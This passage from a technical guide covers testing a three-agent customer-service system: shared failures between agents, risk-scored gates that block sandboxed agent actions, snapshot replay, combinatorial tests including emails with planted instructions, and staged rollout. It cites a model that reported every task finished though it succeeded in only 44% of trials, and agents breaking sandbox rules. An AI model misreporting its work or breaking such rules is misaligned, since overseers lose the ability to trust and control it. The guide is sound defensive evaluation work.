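| Another model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Another model, other vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Part of this overlap could come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But failures also coincided when the agents never saw each other's output.

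Using a different model for the second agent reduced shared failures only slightly. On tasks where the first agent failed, the second also failed 92% of the time with the same model and 87% of the time with Google's. This is probably because some tasks were hard for every model. Changing the model removes the failures that agents share because they use the same model, but not those they share because the task is hard.

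A model can look like a more independent partner than it is because it makes more errors on its own. With the smaller Mistral model, both agents failed on 74% of the tasks that either failed, compared with 79% for Google's model, but the smaller model made many more errors on its own. After adjusting for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model consistently weakened the link between failures, while also changing the vendor made no consistent difference.

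That is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding about companies, because the effect they found was small and they compared hundreds of models rather than three. For avoiding shared errors, giving Checker a different model matters more than giving it a different vendor. A second vendor still protects against outages and updates that change every agent on the same day.

Shared errors can also distort the tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. If the company grades Notify's messages with a similar model, Notify's true error rate may be well above the measured 10%.

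### Reliability without assuming independence

The Fréchet bounds are always valid but often too wide to be useful. Suppose four agents in a chain are each right 75% of the time. Their errors could fall on entirely different cases, so the guaranteed rate at which all four are right is zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range with measurements of how often agents succeed together. Four agents have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of success and failure. A program finds the lowest chance that all four succeed under any assignment of probabilities to these combinations that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error. This lower bound holds however the agents' failures are related.

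In a test of four agents using the same model, all four succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. From the success rates of single agents and pairs, the program could guarantee only 25%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41%. That is still well below 53%, but calculating it doesn't require guessing a beta factor.

Fitting a simple formula for dependence to the data on pairs would look more precise but could be badly wrong. Suppose three agents each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three could then succeed together in anywhere from 33% to 46.5% of cases. A standard formula gives 39%, but the data on pairs can't show whether that is right.

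Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which the true figure was 33%. They used the formula to calculate a lower limit that should have been valid 95% of the time. With 250 tasks, the limit was valid in 72 of 200 trials. With 2,000 tasks, it was valid in only two, because more data reduced the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. Estimating a beta factor from pairs of agents and applying it to three or more carries a similar risk.

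A company that can run its whole system on test cases can count how often the system succeeds, so it doesn't need either calculation. The floor is useful when the agents have worked on the same tasks but nobody has run the complete system. It applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that was measured, so a company that moves Records to a new model has to measure again.

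### Why a beta factor for agents would be a guess

The beta factor calculated from Bhardwaj and colleagues' counts is about 0.95 for two agents with the same model and about 0.88 when the second agent uses Google's model. Both are far above the 0.2 in the example, but neither is safe to use for Notify and Checker.

The agents in that experiment failed more than a third of their tasks. Failures overlapped much less in a smaller run with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, where the first agent failed 1.7% of tasks and the second failed 5.9%. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 29%, compared with 79% to 90% when the first agent used Mistral Small and the second used Google's model or Mistral Small. The 29% figure is based on only 33 joint failures, and the first agent's better work also made the second agent's task easier.

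Nuclear analysts have better data because many plants run similar pumps for decades and report their failures. A company may change an agent's model several times a year, and each change could alter both its error rate and the errors it shares with other agents. Agents also do different work in different companies, so pooling their records would help less than pooling pump records. Pumps are also rarely attacked by someone who has studied them, whereas an attacker can choose emails that mislead both agents.

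The company's own logs can be misleading too. The software holds a message for someone to look at when Notify and Checker disagree, but sends it when both choose the same wrong status. Unless a customer complains, the log therefore includes the errors that Checker caught but not the ones both agents made. A beta factor estimated from such a log would be too low. Staff can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of the messages on which the agents agreed.

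The reviewer can often decide without a beta factor. Suppose the company will accept both agents being wrong in at most 2% of difficult cases. If each agent is wrong in 1% of these cases, the upper Fréchet bound on both being wrong is 1%, so the safeguard passes however the errors are related. If each is wrong in 20%, both would be wrong in 4% even if their errors were independent, so the company needs a better safeguard unless it has evidence that the agents tend to be wrong on different cases.

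Notify and Checker each have an error rate of 10%, so they could both be wrong in anywhere from 0 to 10% of cases. That range includes the limit, so the company should test them on the same cases, using correct answers supplied by people. If they are never wrong together in 150 difficult cases, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. But if the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no joint errors is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. The company should plan for several hundred cases and test this pair before safeguards that would meet the limit even at their upper bound.

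## Testing the changed system and releasing it in stages

The company has no record of Notify and Checker working on the same case, so it needs new cases to test them together. For some other questions, it can start with its logs. Zhao and colleagues studied how much one can learn about a change from an existing agent's logs, and when one has to run the agent again.

### What old logs can settle

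In the AGENT-RISK experiments, an agent works in a sandboxed command line, and each action gets a risk score before it runs. The logs come from runs in which every action was allowed to run, whatever its score. The proposed change is a gate that blocks actions with high scores. A stopping gate ends the run at the first such action, while a retry gate blocks the action and lets the agent try something else.

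Replay recomputes what the gate would have done at each recorded step, up to the first step where it would have departed from the old rule. This sorts the runs into three groups:

- **Runs that act as before.** The gate would have blocked nothing, so the outcome is already in the log.
- **Runs that the new rule stops.** The log shows what happened up to the stop. The organisation has to declare how it counts the rest, for instance as a failed task with no further harm.
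- **Runs that continue.** The agent carries on after a refusal. No log shows what it does next, because the old system never refused anything.

The harm rate under the new gate is the sum of three parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm, as before}) + P(\text{harm, stopped}) + P(\text{harm, continues})$$

Replay can supply the first two, but the third needs new runs unless the log contains similar situations or the organisation can accept a range.

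Even the second part depends on what the log contains. In an example from the paper, a run has four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a gate that blocks anything above 0.94 would end the run at the third action. If the log records only that the run caused harm at some point, the reviewer can't tell whether the harm came from the second action, which the gate allows, or from the fourth, which it prevents. When the log included the timing of harm, 300 runs were enough to show with 95% confidence that one stopping gate's harm rate was at most 6.4%, whereas the best available limit without the timing was 15.9%. More runs without the timing would not have removed the ambiguity.

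The outcome assumed for stopped runs may also be wrong. In a log of 1,000 runs, replay gave a harm rate of 3.9% for a stopping gate, assuming that stopped runs cause no later harm. The gate stopped 372 runs before any harm occurred. If a fifth of those later caused harm, perhaps because a job was left half-finished, the rate would be 0.039 + 0.372 × 0.2, or about 11%. The same problem arises when the company's software cancels a message, because the customer may still be waiting for an answer.

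### Rerunning what the log leaves open

A snapshot is a saved state of the system from which a run can resume. The largest experiment used 7,200 logged runs, with a snapshot before every action that scored above a low threshold. Zhao and colleagues replayed the log for each of two retry gates, the second stricter than the first. They restored the snapshot at the first action the gate blocked and let the agent continue from there with the gate in place. To check the estimates from these replays, they also ran both gates live on the same 7,200 tasks, fixing their predictions before reading the live results.

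They also set the approval limits in advance. A gate had to keep harm at or below 0.25 and task success at or above 0.37, after allowing for sampling error.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would block an action | 14% | 41% |
| Possible harm rate from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Harm rate after the reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Harm rate in live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |
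| Decision, from reruns and from live runs | Decline | Approve |

The log alone wasn't enough to decide either gate, because both ranges include 0.25. The low end of each range assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the high end assumes that it breaks the rules whenever it has a step left.

For gate 2, the estimate comes from three counts. Among the runs that would have gone as before, 387 caused harm. Another 23 had already caused harm when the gate blocked their last permitted step, so they needed no rerun. The reruns produced 730 more:

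$$\frac{387 + 23 + 730}{7{,}200} \approx 0.158$$

In live runs, gate 1 failed and gate 2 passed. Assuming as a shortcut that every refusal ends the run would have reversed both results, because it puts gate 1's harm at 0.2445, just inside the limit, and gate 2's success at 0.334, which is too low.

The reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably. However, this count excludes the 7,200 runs in the log. If an organisation had to produce those runs specially, the live test would have taken less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. The method therefore suits a company that already keeps good logs and snapshots.

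The 16,456 snapshots also took up 441 GB of storage. Zhao and colleagues worked out afterwards that 6,332 snapshots, taking 173 GB, would have been enough to measure harm. A snapshot is needed only before an action that scores higher than every earlier action in the run, because the first action the gate blocks will always be one of these, whatever the threshold. In the run with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, the fourth action doesn't need a snapshot because the third scored higher.

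In all four comparisons that used reruns, live harm was slightly higher than the estimate, by 0.001 to 0.008. A company whose estimate is only just inside its limit should therefore collect more evidence before approving the change.

### What a snapshot has to contain

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes snapshots that save the state of the tools and the agent's memory as well as the conversation, which isn't enough on its own. The method takes each snapshot just before a simulated user replies, so testers can try several replies from the same starting point. The company could use this method to test how its agents handle an angry reply, an automatic reply and a reply with planted instructions.

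The agent should also see no sign that the run was restarted. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a resumed agent gets the recorded messages with nothing added, a new random seed, and only as many steps as it had left. As one control, the paper resumes runs from the beginning and compares them with ordinary runs. If the results differ, the restoring process is probably at fault.

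A snapshot of the three agents needs to include the case notes, the database, the query tool's stored copies, the queue of outgoing messages, the remaining model quota and the time. In the refund case, Records used a stored copy that was 58 minutes old. If testers restore that state the next morning without resetting the clock, the copy will have expired, Records will fetch the correct decision, and the test will miss the fault. Zhao and colleagues checked only that the files matched, which would not reveal a wrong clock.

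*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) explains that replaying a run restores the recorded state and the history of what the system accepted or rejected. The model doesn't have to produce the same words again. Restoring a snapshot can't unsend emails that have left the company, so reruns must use a dummy email service.

### Testing an agent on what another left behind

Zhao and colleagues also tested two agents in relay. The first worked on a task for up to seven steps, and the second continued in the same workspace for up to eight. The researchers ran 1,600 tasks and counted how often the second agent broke the sandbox's rules.

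| How the second agent started | Share of runs in which it broke the rules |
|---|---|
| From a clean workspace | 0.178 |
| From a snapshot of what the first agent had left | 0.118 to 0.119 |
| In the live relay | 0.115 |

A test that started from a clean workspace overstated the harm by more than half, because it left out the first agent's changes to the files. In other systems, a clean start could just as easily understate the harm. For example, if testers write tidy case notes for Notify, they leave out the mistakes and odd phrasing that Intake and Records produce.

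The first agent broke the rules in 16.9% of the relays and the second in 11.5%. If the violations were independent, both agents would have broken the rules in about 2% of relays. Both did in 8.5%, more than four times as often. The Fréchet bounds put the rate at which both broke the rules anywhere from 0 to 11.5%. Accounting for each task's risk raised the lower bound to 3.1%, but only the runs from shared snapshots gave an accurate estimate, 8.4% to 8.5%.

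### Where replay stops helping

Replay almost never works with a new model. The new model reproduced none of the 99 logged runs, so the true share it can reproduce is probably below 4%. Even the same model reproduced only two of the 99 after a change to the low-level software that ran it, and one after a change of numerical precision. If the company moves Records to another model, it will have to run its saved cases from the beginning.

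Longer runs also leave more uncertain. In a log of 600 runs, a retry gate would have left 77% of the runs unchanged at the first step but only 57% unchanged over 40 steps.

All these results come from one family of models in two environments, the command line and a simulated airline booking service. The agents weren't trying to evade oversight. The close match between reruns and live runs is good evidence that the method works under these conditions, but a company still has to check that nothing undeclared has changed in its own system.

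The company can sort Notify's old messages the same way. Suppose the log has 6,000 messages, and in 30 cases Records corrected the result after Notify had used it. In 24 of these, the database had already changed, so the new check would cancel the message. In the other six, the decision changed later, so Notify would have to send a correction. All 30 cases need reruns because Notify has never dealt with a cancellation or sent a correction to a customer.

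For the remaining 5,970, replay can show that the status would have been correct, but not how customers would have replied, because the recorded emails come from people who heard from staff. Customers who get automatic messages may write more often or ask different questions, and only a trial with real customers can show whether they do.

### Which combinations to test

The changed system can face many conditions. For example, ten settings with two values each have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how six tests can cover every pair of values for any two of the ten settings.

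The first test uses the normal value of every setting. Each setting takes its other value in exactly three of the remaining five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each setting gets a different set of three.

| Setting | Normal value | Other value | Tests with the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored customer record | Current | Out of date | 2, 3, 4 |
| Refunds in the case | One | Two | 2, 3, 5 |
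| Customer's email | Ordinary | Contains planted instructions | 2, 3, 6 |
| Customer's mail program | Sends no automatic replies | Replies to everything | 2, 4, 5 |
| Customer's account | Open | Closed | 2, 4, 6 |
| Model quota | Plenty left | Nearly used up | 2, 5, 6 |
| Email service | Prompt | Delayed | 3, 4, 5 |
| Another open case with a similar number | No | Yes | 3, 4, 6 |
| Staff change the decision during the case | No | Yes | 3, 5, 6 |
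| Approval for lookups of closed accounts | Required | Dropped | 4, 5, 6 |

For any two settings, test 1 covers both normal values. Each setting is changed in three of the other five tests, so the two groups of three must overlap, and at least one test has both settings changed. No two settings are changed in the same three tests, so at least one test has only the first setting changed and at least one has only the second changed.

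The last row represents another team's pending proposal to drop the approval. Including it tests the two changes together before either goes live.

The argument for testing pairs is that few faults need many conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. According to NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. No failure needed more than six values in the medical devices, browser and web server that Kuhn and colleagues compared with the NASA system.

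Testing pairs has worked less well elsewhere. According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), studies have found that it could identify from 50% to 97% of faults. The system most like an agent in the 2004 comparison planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing pairs found over 80% of some kinds of fault in its planning software, but only about half of the faults in its interfaces and in the engine that ran it.

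These figures also include only reported faults. A fault that needs seven conditions is harder to trigger, so it is less likely to be in the data. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will find every defect, even when tests combine four to six conditions. Researchers have applied the method to deep learning, but *TestifAI* (2026) says the method assumes that most failures involve few factors. The NASA percentages may not hold for agents.

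Testing every combination of three values needs at least 12 tests for ten settings, twice as many as for pairs. The leak in the three-agent system depended on three conditions, so tests that cover only pairs could miss it. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may also work less well where faults depend on the order of events, as the late refund correction does. The company should therefore write separate tests for the dangers that the closure and STPA revealed, and use the six combinations to look for faults that nobody has thought of.

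### Finding the cause of a failed test

Suppose tests 3, 5 and 6 fail. The changed decision is the only setting that has its other value in exactly those three tests, so the tester looks there first. The template's four statuses don't include "refused", so Notify cannot tell a customer that an approval was a mistake. The company adds a fifth fixed message asking the customer to disregard the last status and wait for a member of staff to write.

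In the next round, tests 3 and 5 fail. Three pairs of settings fit the pattern: two refunds with a delayed email, two refunds with a changed decision, and a delayed email with a changed decision. To tell them apart, the tester restores a snapshot from test 5 and switches one setting at a time back to normal. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* calls this a counterfactual fork, and cautions that it doesn't prove a cause unless the tester repeats it and controls for other differences.

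The failure still occurs with only one refund, but not when email arrives promptly or the decision stays the same. The email service had delayed the false "approved" message and delivered the correction first, so the customer read the false status last. The company changes the software to hold each correction until the email service confirms that it delivered the first message. If confirmation takes more than five minutes, the software alerts staff.

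### How many times to run each test

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so one run per combination isn't enough. By the calculation used for the daily tests, 300 runs without a failure give about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no more than about 1%.

This applies to each combination separately. Running six combinations 50 times each also gives 300 runs, but some pairs of conditions occur in only one combination, and 50 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 6% for those pairs. The company needs 1,800 runs to test each combination 300 times.

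Repeated runs from one snapshot also provide narrower evidence than runs from different cases. Ten reruns of each of the 30 logged cases give 300 runs but cover only 30 situations. They show how much the agents' behavior varies in those situations, but not how the agents would behave in situations missing from the log.

Testers also need to know the right answer for each run, and the agent's own report is unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted its work as finished in every trial, although an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. For most of Notify's messages, the testers enter the decision in the test database themselves, so software can compare each message with that decision.

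When no such answer exists, testers can compare the results of related inputs. For example, adding a greeting to a customer's email should not change the status. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts software testing to agents that vary from run to run, includes tests of this kind. It also includes mutation testing, in which testers introduce a fault on purpose to see whether their tests detect it. For instance, the company could switch off the check against the live database. If all its tests still pass, they can't show that the check works.

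### A small first group

Tests will still miss some faults. After many outages caused by releases, Google assumes any new release may contain bugs, according to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017). A common precaution is a canary, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The rest of the service, which runs without the change, is the control. An automated service at Google analyses hundreds of thousands of changes a day in this way, including changes to settings and data.

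*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze expects canaries to prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is only a rough indication of the benefit, because the estimate is Waze's own and was published by a company that helped build the release software.

The company should set its limits before the trial begins. Otherwise it could choose a definition of harm or an acceptable rate that its results happen to meet. It should also set the length of the trial in advance. If staff restart the count after every failure and wait for 300 good messages in a row, even a system with a serious fault will pass eventually.

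Trying a change on a small group of customers limits the damage but provides evidence slowly. Notify sends 300 messages a day, so a trial with 10% of customers would produce about 30 a day. If 1% of messages are false, the chance of seeing no false messages on the first day is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. The trial would take about ten days to reach 300 messages.

The control group is useful only if the trial doesn't affect it, which is hard to ensure when the agents share data. If the trial increases the number of replies and the agents run short of model requests, both groups will slow down, and comparing them will show no difference even though the change caused the delay. A misleading note from the trial can also reach the old version of Notify through the shared case notes, which makes the control look worse and the change look safer. Cloudflare's gradual permission change also lacked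 an isolated first group, because each bad file went to the whole network.

The company can reduce interference between the two versions by assigning each customer to a single version, giving the trial its own notes and reserving part of the quota for it. The versions still share a database, so they are not fully separated. The company should also compare both groups of customers with the weeks before the trial, which would reveal a fault that affects everyone.

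A successful trial is evidence only about the kind of action it covered. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a class of actions, without using evidence from one class to justify authority in another. If Notify sends status messages for a month without an error, that is still little evidence about whether it should ask customers for payment.

### What a rollback leaves behind

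Rolling back to the earlier version stops the new version from acting, but it doesn't remove the messages the new version has already sent to customers or the entries it has written in the notes.

The old version may also misread those entries. The old Notify doesn't recognise the mark Records now puts on provisional results, so after a rollback it could tell staff that an unconfirmed refund has been approved. Restoring the notes from a snapshot taken before the trial would remove the provisional results but would also erase every request customers had sent since.

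The company therefore needs a list of what the trial changed. Each note and message should include the version that produced it. In a rollback, staff first stop outgoing messages, let Records confirm or remove its provisional results, and write to customers who may have received a false status. They restart the old version of Notify only after completing these steps.

The software may also crash just after sending a message, restart with no record that the message went out, and send it again. In one remedy that Jarmak describes, the software records the intended action under a unique number before attempting it. After a crash, it retries with the same number, and the receiving service either returns the earlier result or refers the case to a person. The company would have to confirm that its email service supports this.

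The agents must also be unable to access the records needed for recovery. Jarmak recounts an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and the data for restoring it. A warning in the prompt does not remove such access. In the three-agent system, the list of sent messages and the switch that stops further messages should therefore be controlled by an account that none of the agents can use.

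### The test plan and the decision

The company now tests the fixed template together with the safeguards from the refund case. Because the sending software now reads the live database, the reviewer recomputes the closure, and finds no path for private details to leave or for a status to reach the wrong customer. The company also caps Notify at five messages per case per day. The system and the results in this table are invented.

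| Test | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 logged cases, rerun ten times each from saved states | No false status without a correction or an alert to staff within five minutes | None in 300 runs |
| Six combinations of settings, 300 runs each | The same, and no message to the wrong customer | None in 1,800 runs, after the two repairs |
| Planted instructions and automatic replies | Only fixed text leaves the company, and no case exceeds the cap | Passed |
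| The live database check switched off on purpose | The tests must detect false statuses | Passed |
| Notify and Checker on 400 difficult cases | Both wrong in at most 2% | Failed: both wrong in nine cases, or 2.25% |
| Simulated busiest hour | At most 900 of the 1,000 model requests | Passed: 880 |
| Staff stop all messages during a provider outage | No message leaves after they use the switch | Passed |

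The company rejects the original proposal, which would have let Notify write freely to any outside address. It approves the fixed messages for statuses that software can confirm in the database. When a status depends on what the customer wrote, staff still write to the customer, because Checker failed its test. The company waits until the trial is over to act on the other team's proposal to drop the approval for closed accounts, so that it can tell which change caused any difference.

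The trial starts with 10% of customers for ten days. Staff read all of the roughly 30 daily messages after they are sent, because approving them beforehand would slow Notify down and could hide late corrections. The trial stops if a message goes to the wrong customer or a false status stays uncorrected for five minutes without an alert. If neither happens, the company extends the release to half of its customers for another ten days and then to all of them, with staff checking a random 30 messages a day.

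The approval names the versions of the models, prompts and tools that the company tested. The review reopens if:

- a model changes, or the daily tests show that an agent behaves differently;
- someone adds a message, a field or a destination to the template;
- another agent or program begins to read or write the case notes;
- the agents use more than 900 model requests in an hour;
- the trial exceeds a limit or reveals a connection that the map lacks;
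- three months pass without a full review.

If a connection is missing, the reviewer returns to the map and repeats the later steps. For a template change, the reviewer can start with the closure and rerun the tests that involve messages. If the company later improves Checker, it can test the new version on fresh difficult cases and propose those messages as a separate change.
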